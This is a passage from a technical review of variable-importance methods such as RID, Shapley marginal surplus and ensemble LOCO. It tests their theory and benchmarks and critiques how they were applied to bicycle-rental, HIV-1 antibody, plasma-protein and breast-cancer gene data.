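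Their solution combines the samples. Let $\mathcal{R}_b$ be the Rashomon set for bootstrap sample $D_b$, and let $\phi_j(f, D_b)$ be the importance of feature $j$ to model $f$ in that sample. The Rashomon importance distribution (RID), estimated from $B$ samples, is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RID}}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\bigl|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f, D_b) \le k\}\bigr|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}.$$

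This is the share of accurate models that give the feature an importance of at most $k$, averaged over the samples. It isn't the probability that the population importance is at most $k$. Every model in a set counts equally, whether it is the best or only just within the margin. For classes with continuous parameters, the share is measured by volume instead of by counting models, so the result can depend on how the analyst parametrises the models.

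Donnelly and colleagues prove that, at any given $k$, 471 bootstrap samples are enough to bring the estimate within 0.075 of its limit with high probability. Their text gives this probability as 90%, but their formula gives 99%. The result concerns only the number of bootstrap samples and doesn't show how close the limit is to the data-generating process.

Donnelly and colleagues need two conditions to connect the distribution to the process. First, the losses of the models in the Rashomon sets must approach those of the true function, which can't happen if the class is misspecified. Second, models with nearly the right loss must also have nearly the right importance. The range formula above supports this second condition for CFI under squared loss, but the condition can fail for PFI. Donnelly and colleagues argue that it is realistic for linear models, but the models $c\,(x_1 - x_2)$ from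 the earlier example of two identical features are a counterexample.

They tested the method on four artificial processes with 28 features in total, using small decision trees as the model class. From one training set per process, they computed an interval for each feature's PFI. They calculated the PFI of the true function in 500 new data sets, and 95% of the values fell inside the intervals. Each competing method almost always missed the value for at least one feature. Separating relevant from irrelevant features was easier, and four of the simpler methods also did it without error.

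These results are encouraging, because two of the processes apply a threshold to a sum of smooth curves, which small trees can only approximate. But the features in the printed equations are independent, so the test left out the cases where PFI is least reliable. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the intervals are narrow enough to be useful.

### Sampling strong models

*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi, 2024) argues that an average over accurate models can still be wrong, because there is only one true process and averaging different explanations helps only if their errors cancel. It directs this objection at model class reliance, which it describes as an average. Fisher and colleagues define that measure as a range, so the objection applies better to the mean of the RID.

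De Marchi and colleagues are equally critical of explaining a single accurate model. In their example, $Y$ is $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, and $X_3$ is a noisy copy of the same sum. $X_3$ has the highest correlation with $Y$, so boosted trees split on it first, although it adds nothing once $X_1$ and $X_2$ are available. The example works only if the noise in $X_3$ is separate from the noise in $Y$, but the printed equation uses the same symbol for both. Taken literally, the equation would make $X_3$ a near-copy of $Y$ and the best predictor.

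They conclude that only refitting can guarantee a score of zero for such a feature, because replacing its values must raise the loss of any model that uses it. They overlook CFI, which is zero for $X_3$ under any model if the analyst redraws $X_3$ from the correct distribution.

Their own method draws random sets of at least two features and cross-validates a model on each set. It then removes each feature in turn, refits the model, and records the rise in loss. Finally, it keeps only the most accurate sets, the top 25% in their tests, and averages each feature's contributions to them. It resembles SAGE with refitting, but ignores sets of features that predict poorly.

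The scores depend on the cutoff. Take the earlier example, in which $Y$ depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.95 with $X_1$, and add an unrelated feature $X_3$. Suppose all the models are optimal for their features and the method draws sets of two and three features equally often. If it keeps only the sets that reach the lowest risk, all of which contain $X_1$, then $X_1$ scores 0.28 and the others score zero. This gives $X_1$ more credit than its LOCO of 0.0975 and still gives the proxy none, which seems a sensible compromise. But the set $\{X_2, X_3\}$ has an excess risk of only 0.0975, and if the cutoff admits that set, the score of $X_2$, averaged over the sets that contain $X_2$, rises to 0.18. Keeping a fixed percentage of the sets therefore doesn't define a fixed property of the data-generating process.

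The method ranked first or second in all six simulations with boosted trees. For the three with the strongest correlations, de Marchi and colleagues measured the angle between the vector of scores and the vector they considered correct. The method's angles were 0.06, 0.28 and 0.44 radians, compared with 0.12, 0.62 and 0.64 for LOCO. SHAP, which divides up the predictions of a single boosted model, had angles of 1.03, 0.45 and 1.33. LOCO's larger angles partly reflect the choice of target, since LOCO is meant to give little credit to features with good substitutes.

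They also split four real data sets in half and compared the scores from the two halves. The angle between the two sets of scores averaged 0.52 for their method and 0.72 for LOCO, and their method had the smaller angle in three of the four data sets. They acknowledge that a method's scores can be consistent and still be wrong.

### Explaining an ensemble or averaging its members' scores

Breiman suggested resolving the ambiguity by combining many accurate models into one better model. Fisher and colleagues reply that the same ambiguity may then arise among ensembles, because many different ensembles may also fit the data well. Paillard and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether an analyst with $B$ fitted models should average their predictions and compute importance once, or compute importance for each model and average the scores.

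Under squared loss, the two procedures give the same expected CFI if the analyst redraws the feature once from the correct distribution, because CFI is then linear in the model's predictions.

LOCO is different because it depends on each model's excess risk. Paillard and colleagues split this risk into squared bias and variance. Averaging the predictions of models trained in the same way leaves the bias unchanged and multiplies the variance by

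$$\kappa = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' outputs. They conclude that, apart from sampling error,

$$\text{LOCO error of the ensemble} = \kappa \times \text{average LOCO error of its members}.$$

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, $\kappa$ is 0.55, so the error would fall by 45%. More varied models have a lower correlation, so the error would fall further.

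The proof, however, leaves out any difference in bias between the full and the reduced model. Let $b^2$ and $b_{-j}^2$ be their squared biases, and suppose that $\kappa$ is the same for both. Restoring the missing term gives

$$\text{ensemble error} = \kappa \times \text{member error} + (1-\kappa)\,(b_{-j}^2 - b^2).$$

In the first example, linear regression gives $X_2$ a LOCO of 0 instead of 2. An average of linear models is still linear, so combining any number of them leaves the error at $-2$. With $\kappa = 0.55$, the published formula gives an error of $-1.1$, while the corrected one gives $-2$.

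Lowering both excess risks can even make LOCO less accurate. Suppose the full model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, and the reduced model has 0.07 and 0.03. Both have an excess risk of 0.10, so their errors cancel and LOCO is correct. Averaging ten models of each kind lowers the excess risks to 0.064 and 0.087, which makes LOCO too high by about 0.02.

### What the benchmarks support

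Paillard and colleagues tested the two procedures on three standard functions, each with 20 features and as much noise variance as signal variance:

| Benchmark | Signal | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman 1 | $10\sin(\pi X_0X_1) + 20(X_2 - 0.5)^2 + 10X_3 + 5X_4$ | independent |
| G-function | $\prod_j (\lvert 4X_j - 2\rvert + a_j)/(1 + a_j)$, with $a_j = j$ for $j \le 5$ and 100 otherwise | correlation 0.3 |
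| Ishigami | $\sin X_0 + 7\sin^2 X_1 + 0.1X_2^4\sin X_0$ | correlation 0.3 |

The main comparison used neural networks trained on bootstrap samples from 512 cases and was repeated with 100 random seeds. Explaining the ensemble gave more accurate LOCO values on all three functions and better separated relevant from irrelevant features. The ensembles also predicted better than their members. The advantage persisted with a larger network and 100 features, 25 of them relevant.

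On Friedman 1, they also split the error of the importance estimates into squared bias and variance. Averaging the members' scores sometimes gave the lower variance, but the bias of the individual models remained and made the total error larger. This matches the theory, since each member's LOCO includes that member's excess risk.

The benchmarks favour averaging in one respect, because Paillard and colleagues chose functions that both of their learners, networks and forests, can represent almost perfectly with enough data. They did this so that they could ignore approximation error, so the results don't cover the case in which the formula fails. For forests, the members are single trees of unlimited depth, which fit much of the noise, so averaging their scores is a weak alternative. The reference values are estimates from samples of 100,000 cases.

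The two procedures differed negligibly for CFI, as expected, and the gain for PFI was barely visible. The PFI result may not extend to strongly correlated features. Suppose $X_2$ and $X_3$ are irrelevant and nearly identical, and each model includes a term $c\,(x_2 - x_3)$, where $c$ varies independently between models with mean 0 and variance 1. Each model's PFI for $X_2$ is about $2c^2$, so the scores average 2. In an ensemble of ten, the averaged coefficient has variance 0.1, so the expected PFI is 0.2. The benchmarks could not show such a gain because their correlations were at most 0.3.

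Paillard and colleagues repeated the LOCO comparison with TabICL, the pretrained network for tabular data. TabICL is convenient for LOCO because it reads the training cases as part of its input, so removing a feature requires a new input table but no retraining. LOCO scores from ensembles of ten were again much more accurate than the average of the members' scores. Both procedures separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly, so the ensembles' advantage was in estimating the size of the scores. The comparison shows how to use TabICL, but not whether it estimates importance better than a tuned forest or a super learner.

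With automated search, LOCO also requires the analyst to run the search for both the full and the reduced model. If the search in the first example found the optimal full model but only a linear regression after $X_1$ was removed, the LOCO of $X_1$ would be 3 instead of 1. An analyst who puts more effort into the full model than into the reduced ones can therefore make every feature look more important than it is.

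## Analyses of real data

In real data nobody knows the population importance, so researchers have to judge a score by the assumptions behind it and by evidence from outside the analysis.

### Bicycle rentals

The random forest from the opening example predicts daily rentals with a typical test error of 623 bicycles. Ewald and colleagues compute its PFI and LOCO under squared loss. The two rankings can differ without either being wrong, because the features are correlated. Temperature and season, for example, both indicate the time of year, which lowers their LOCO but not their PFI.

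Ewald and colleagues then use LOCO to draw the stronger conclusion that at least six features are each associated with rentals given all the other features: weather situation, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday. The paper's introduction puts humidity and the number of days since data collection began in LOCO's top six, but neither is among these six. Their rule for LOCO also requires both the full and the reduced model to be optimal, and nobody has shown this for a forest with default settings.

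For three of the six features, the conclusion is false. The data include the number of days since the start of 2011, which identifies the date and therefore the season, month and weekday. Given the day number, each of these features is constant and can't be associated with anything, so its population LOCO is zero. A positive score can only come from imperfect models or sampling error. The scores are probably positive because a forest can't do calendar arithmetic. To recover the weekday from the day number, a tree would have to cut two years into more than a hundred weeks and then split each week into days. Including the weekday makes these splits unnecessary, so its score probably reflects a limitation of the forest.

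Temperature, wind speed and the weather situation don't follow from the date in this way, if we assume that the same date could have had different weather. All three are very plausibly associated with rentals, but LOCO alone doesn't establish this. A feature that accounts for 1% of the variance would raise the typical error from 623 to about 653 bicycles. An irrelevant feature would get the same score if the reduced forest's excess risk were larger than the full forest's by 1% of the variance.

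To check the result, the data scientist could drop the day number or replace it with the year, which would make the question about weekdays meaningful. She could compute CFI for temperature, which requires a good model of temperature given the date and the other weather variables, but not an optimal model of rentals. She could also hold out whole weeks instead of single days. Neighbouring days resemble each other, so a forest tested on scattered days can do well by predicting roughly the same rentals as on the days either side.

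### Resistance of HIV-1 to an antibody

VRC01 is an antibody that neutralises many strains of HIV-1. It binds to the virus's envelope protein where the virus attaches to CD4, a receptor on human immune cells. Two randomised trials tested whether VRC01 prevents infection, and researchers wanted to know which envelope features make a virus resistant. Testing all of the thousands of candidate features in the trial data would have meant losing most of the statistical power. Importance scores from laboratory data offered a way to choose which features to test.

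*Prediction of VRC01 neutralization sensitivity by HIV-1 gp160 sequence features* (Magaret, Benkeser and colleagues, 2019) analyses 611 laboratory viruses made from the blood samples of infected people. The data contain about 800 features of the envelope's amino acid sequence, which biologists have sorted into overlapping groups. Williamson and colleagues reanalysed the data, as did Zhao and Williamson. In their main analyses, the outcome is whether a low concentration of VRC01 is enough to neutralise half the virus.

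| Analysis | Learner | Importance beyond | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson and colleagues, main | super learner | geographic region | binding footprint, CD4 binding sites, exposed surface, co-varying sites, glycosylation sites |
| Williamson and colleagues, supplementary | super learner | all other features | binding footprint |
| Zhao and Williamson, refitting | lasso | all other features | binding footprint, CD4 binding sites, exposed surface |
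| Zhao and Williamson, minipatch | lasso | all other features | the same three, and VRC01-specific glycosylation |

The binding footprint consists of the positions to which VRC01 binds, and glycosylation sites are places where sugars can attach to the protein.

In their main analysis, Williamson and colleagues tested whether each of 13 groups predicts sensitivity better than geographic region alone. Five passed a significance threshold adjusted for the number of tests, with p-values below 0.00001 when performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve. One of the five consists of sites that vary together with the binding footprint, so these sites would predict sensitivity even if they had no effect of their own.

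The supplementary analysis estimates what each group adds to all the other features. Only the binding footprint remained significant (p = 0.0006), and only for the area under the curve. This is consistent with the groups sharing much of their signal. But the outcome also changed, to whether a virus was too resistant for its value to be measured, so conditioning on the other features may not explain the whole difference. Losing significance also doesn't show that a group's importance is zero, especially since the test splits a sample of only 611 viruses.

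Zhao and Williamson used 14 groups, one of which holds the geographic variables. Their refitting and minipatch procedures both ranked the footprint, the CD4 binding sites and the exposed surface among the most important groups. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both procedures use the same viruses and the same learner, a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. If sensitivity depends on a combination of two positions that a weighted sum can't represent, both procedures will miss that dependence.

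The earlier paper gives a reason to worry about this learner. The candidates in its super learner were random forests, boosted trees and penalised regressions, including the lasso. For the outcome that Zhao and Williamson analyse, the forests received between 80% and 95% of the weight in each of ten rounds of cross-validation, while the penalised regressions received 7% in one round and nothing in the other nine. The forests also predicted best on their own. A forest may not be close to optimal with so few viruses, but the lasso was evidently further away. Repeating the minipatch analysis with forests would show which rankings depend on the choice of learner.

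The minipatch procedure adds its own error because each small model receives only five of the 14 groups. A feature that belongs to a single group therefore appears in only 36% of the models. Unless correlated features compensate, the averaged prediction contains about a third of that feature's effect, even with unlimited data. The procedure also gave three overlapping groups identical scores in Zhao and Williamson's simulation, so the high ranks of the footprint, the CD4 sites and the exposed surface may partly reflect one signal counted three times.

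The minipatch intervals were narrower, and more of them excluded zero, partly because refitting used sample splitting. A narrow interval may also be centred on the wrong value, as the forests' intervals were in the earlier simulation. Zhao and Williamson report 90% intervals without correcting for the number of groups. If all 14 groups were irrelevant and their intervals were valid and independent, at least one would lie entirely above zero about half the time.

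### Why single positions are harder to rank than groups

Zhao and Williamson also scored the individual features in the binding footprint. The two procedures' top-20 lists overlapped only partly, though both included features at or near positions 463, 465 and 466. The minipatch procedure gave many features small positive scores with narrow intervals, while refitting gave wider intervals that often included zero.

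A small model shows why correlated features produce this pattern. Suppose that $Y = Z + \varepsilon$, where $Z$ and the noise both have variance 1, and that ten features each measure $Z$ with independent normal errors of variance 0.5. Any two of them have a correlation of 0.67. The best prediction from $k$ of the features leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid X_1, \dots, X_k) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + k}$$

unexplained, in addition to the noise. This is 0.048 with all ten features and 0.053 with nine, so the LOCO of a single feature is 0.005. Removing all ten leaves the full variance of 1, so the LOCO of the group is 0.95, about 190 times as large.

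With 611 test cases, optimal models and no sample splitting, the standard error is 0.10 for the group's score and 0.006 for a single feature's score. The group's score is nearly ten standard errors from zero, while each feature's score is less than one. All ten features are equally important, so any ranking of them reflects only sampling error. Real models add their own errors, and a difference in excess risk of 0.005 is enough to hide a feature's importance or double its score. The lasso adds to the problem because it tends to keep one of several similar features and drop the rest, and a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps.

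Grouping helps only if features outside the group don't carry the same signal. If ten more features outside the group measured $Z$ equally well, the group's LOCO would also be small. Williamson and colleagues recommend using scientific knowledge to group features that are likely to be highly correlated. They mention clustering the features as an alternative but warn that researchers still need to work out how to keep the later tests valid.

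### Plasma proteins and body mass index

Paillard and colleagues predicted body mass index from blood proteins in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their data included 2,922 proteins and 46,382 people. They kept the 50 proteins with the strongest linear associations with body mass index, trained ten boosted-tree models on bootstrap samples, and averaged the models' predictions. In five-fold cross-validation, the ensemble had an $R^2$ of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.54 for the individual models.

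The ensemble's members are not a strong baseline, because Paillard and colleagues deliberately varied their settings, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1, so some were probably poorly tuned. By the earlier formula for averages of models, the gap of 0.08 equals the members' disagreement as a share of the variance, so the average member's excess risk is at least 8% of the variance. A single carefully tuned model might come much closer to the ensemble.

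Paillard and colleagues computed LOCO for the ensemble and, separately, averaged the LOCO scores of its members. Both methods gave high scores to leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, and to FABP4 and adrenomedullin, two proteins with known links to obesity. The methods differed on IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, which bind insulin-like growth factors. The ensemble's scores for these two proteins were clearly positive, whereas the error bars of the averaged scores largely overlapped zero. The SAGE results were similar, with lower averaged scores for IGFBP-1 in particular.

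These results fit the theory that lower excess risk makes LOCO more accurate. However, the error bars show one standard deviation across the five folds, and any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their data, so the bars are not a significance test. The true importance of these proteins is also unknown, so a higher score is not necessarily more accurate.

The preselection limits the conclusions more than the choice between the two methods does. A protein that is unusually high in both very thin and very heavy people may have no linear association with body mass index, like $X_2$ in the first example. Paillard and colleagues would have discarded it before training, so even a flexible model could not use it. The same goes for proteins that are informative only in combination. The boosted trees can find nonlinear effects and interactions among the 50 selected proteins, but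 the other 2,872 get no score.

Preselection also changes what the remaining scores mean. A correct positive LOCO score means that a protein adds predictive information to the other 49, but one of the discarded proteins might make it redundant. If Paillard and colleagues selected the proteins using all participants, the test folds had already influenced the selection. This probably matters little, because with so many participants a chance correlation is typically only about 0.005.

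A simple check would be whether a flexible learner can use the discarded proteins to predict the ensemble's errors on new data. Repeating the analysis in another population would test whether the ranking is stable. Neither check would show which proteins to target with a drug, one of the uses Paillard and colleagues have in mind. For example, fat cells produce leptin, so it may predict body mass index largely because it is a consequence of body fat.

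### Breast-cancer genes with known drivers

Paillard and colleagues also used a data set that comes closer to having a known right answer. It contains the activity of 50 genes in tumours from 572 breast-cancer patients, and the task is to classify the tumours into four subtypes. Earlier research had linked ten of the genes to the subtypes, and these count as drivers. Following earlier studies, Paillard and colleagues shuffled the values of the other 40 genes across patients, which broke any connection with the subtypes.

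They trained ensembles of ten neural networks and of ten logistic regressions, and computed LOCO under cross-entropy. Both ensembles separated the subtypes well, with an area under the curve of about 0.9. Ranking the genes by the ensemble's LOCO recovered the drivers faster than ranking them by the average of the members' scores, especially near the top of the list. The ensemble's scores also separated drivers from the other genes more reliably across ten repetitions.

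This is useful evidence because the features and outcomes are real and the 40 shuffled genes are irrelevant by construction. But the shuffling removes the main difficulty of real gene data. In a tumour, many genes are active together with a driver and predict the subtype almost as well. After the shuffle, the irrelevant genes are no longer correlated with the drivers, so a simple ranking by marginal association might also do well. The ten repetitions reuse the same 572 patients, so they show how much the results depend on the random splits and starting weights, but give little information about how the results would change with new patients.

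The list of drivers is not a perfect reference for LOCO either. If two drivers carry the same information, each has a population LOCO of zero, and the benchmark counts a correct score as a mistake. A harder test would leave the other genes unshuffled and compare the scores with experiments that switch individual genes off. Shuffled features are still useful as negative controls. If an analyst added 40 shuffled proteins to the UK Biobank data and some of them scored as high as IGFBP-1, there would be little reason to trust IGFBP-1's score.

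### What agreement with prior knowledge can show

Zhao and Williamson expected the binding footprint and the CD4 sites to be important before they saw any scores. If the 14 groups were ranked at random, both would be in the top four about 7% of the time, or 23% if their overlap always gave them neighbouring ranks. Their high ranks are therefore some, but not strong, evidence that the scores reflect real biology.

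They are also evidence only about groups that someone predicted in advance. Zhao and Williamson call the high rank of the exposed surface biologically plausible, since an antibody must be able to reach its target. However, biologists had chosen most of the groups because they might affect neutralisation, so almost any top-ranked group would have had a plausible explanation.

Agreement with prior knowledge is weaker evidence when that knowledge comes from the same kind of data. For FABP4, Paillard and colleagues cite a study that also related molecules in the blood to body mass index. Finding the protein again in a different population makes a chance association unlikely. But if FABP4 predicts body mass index only because it is a proxy for something else, it will do so in both studies. Agreement between two importance methods on one data set has the same weakness, because both can assign high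 importance to a strong proxy.

Experiments can separate a feature from its proxies. Williamson and colleagues note that laboratory researchers have altered a virus's sensitivity to VRC01 by changing individual amino acids at the CD4 binding sites. *V5 region in the HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein determines viral sensitivity* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2012) compares two closely related envelopes from a single patient that differed more than twentyfold in sensitivity. Such a comparison holds constant most of the features that vary together across 611 unrelated viruses. The paper attributes the sensitivity to V5, a short stretch of the envelope that contains positions 463, 465 and 466. This is stronger evidence for those positions than their appearance in two lists from the same data.

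The prevention trials provide another test, with new viruses and random assignment to antibody or placebo. *Application of the SLAPNAP statistical learning tool* reports that the trial analysis focuses on the features that Magaret and colleagues ranked highest. These include 26 exposed positions in the VRC01 and CD4 binding footprints and four possible glycosylation sites. If VRC01 protects less well against viruses with a particular feature, that feature matters for prevention or is closely tied to one that does. But an analysis restricted to these features can't discover one that the importance scores missed, and Williamson and colleagues recommend analysing all the feature groups as well.
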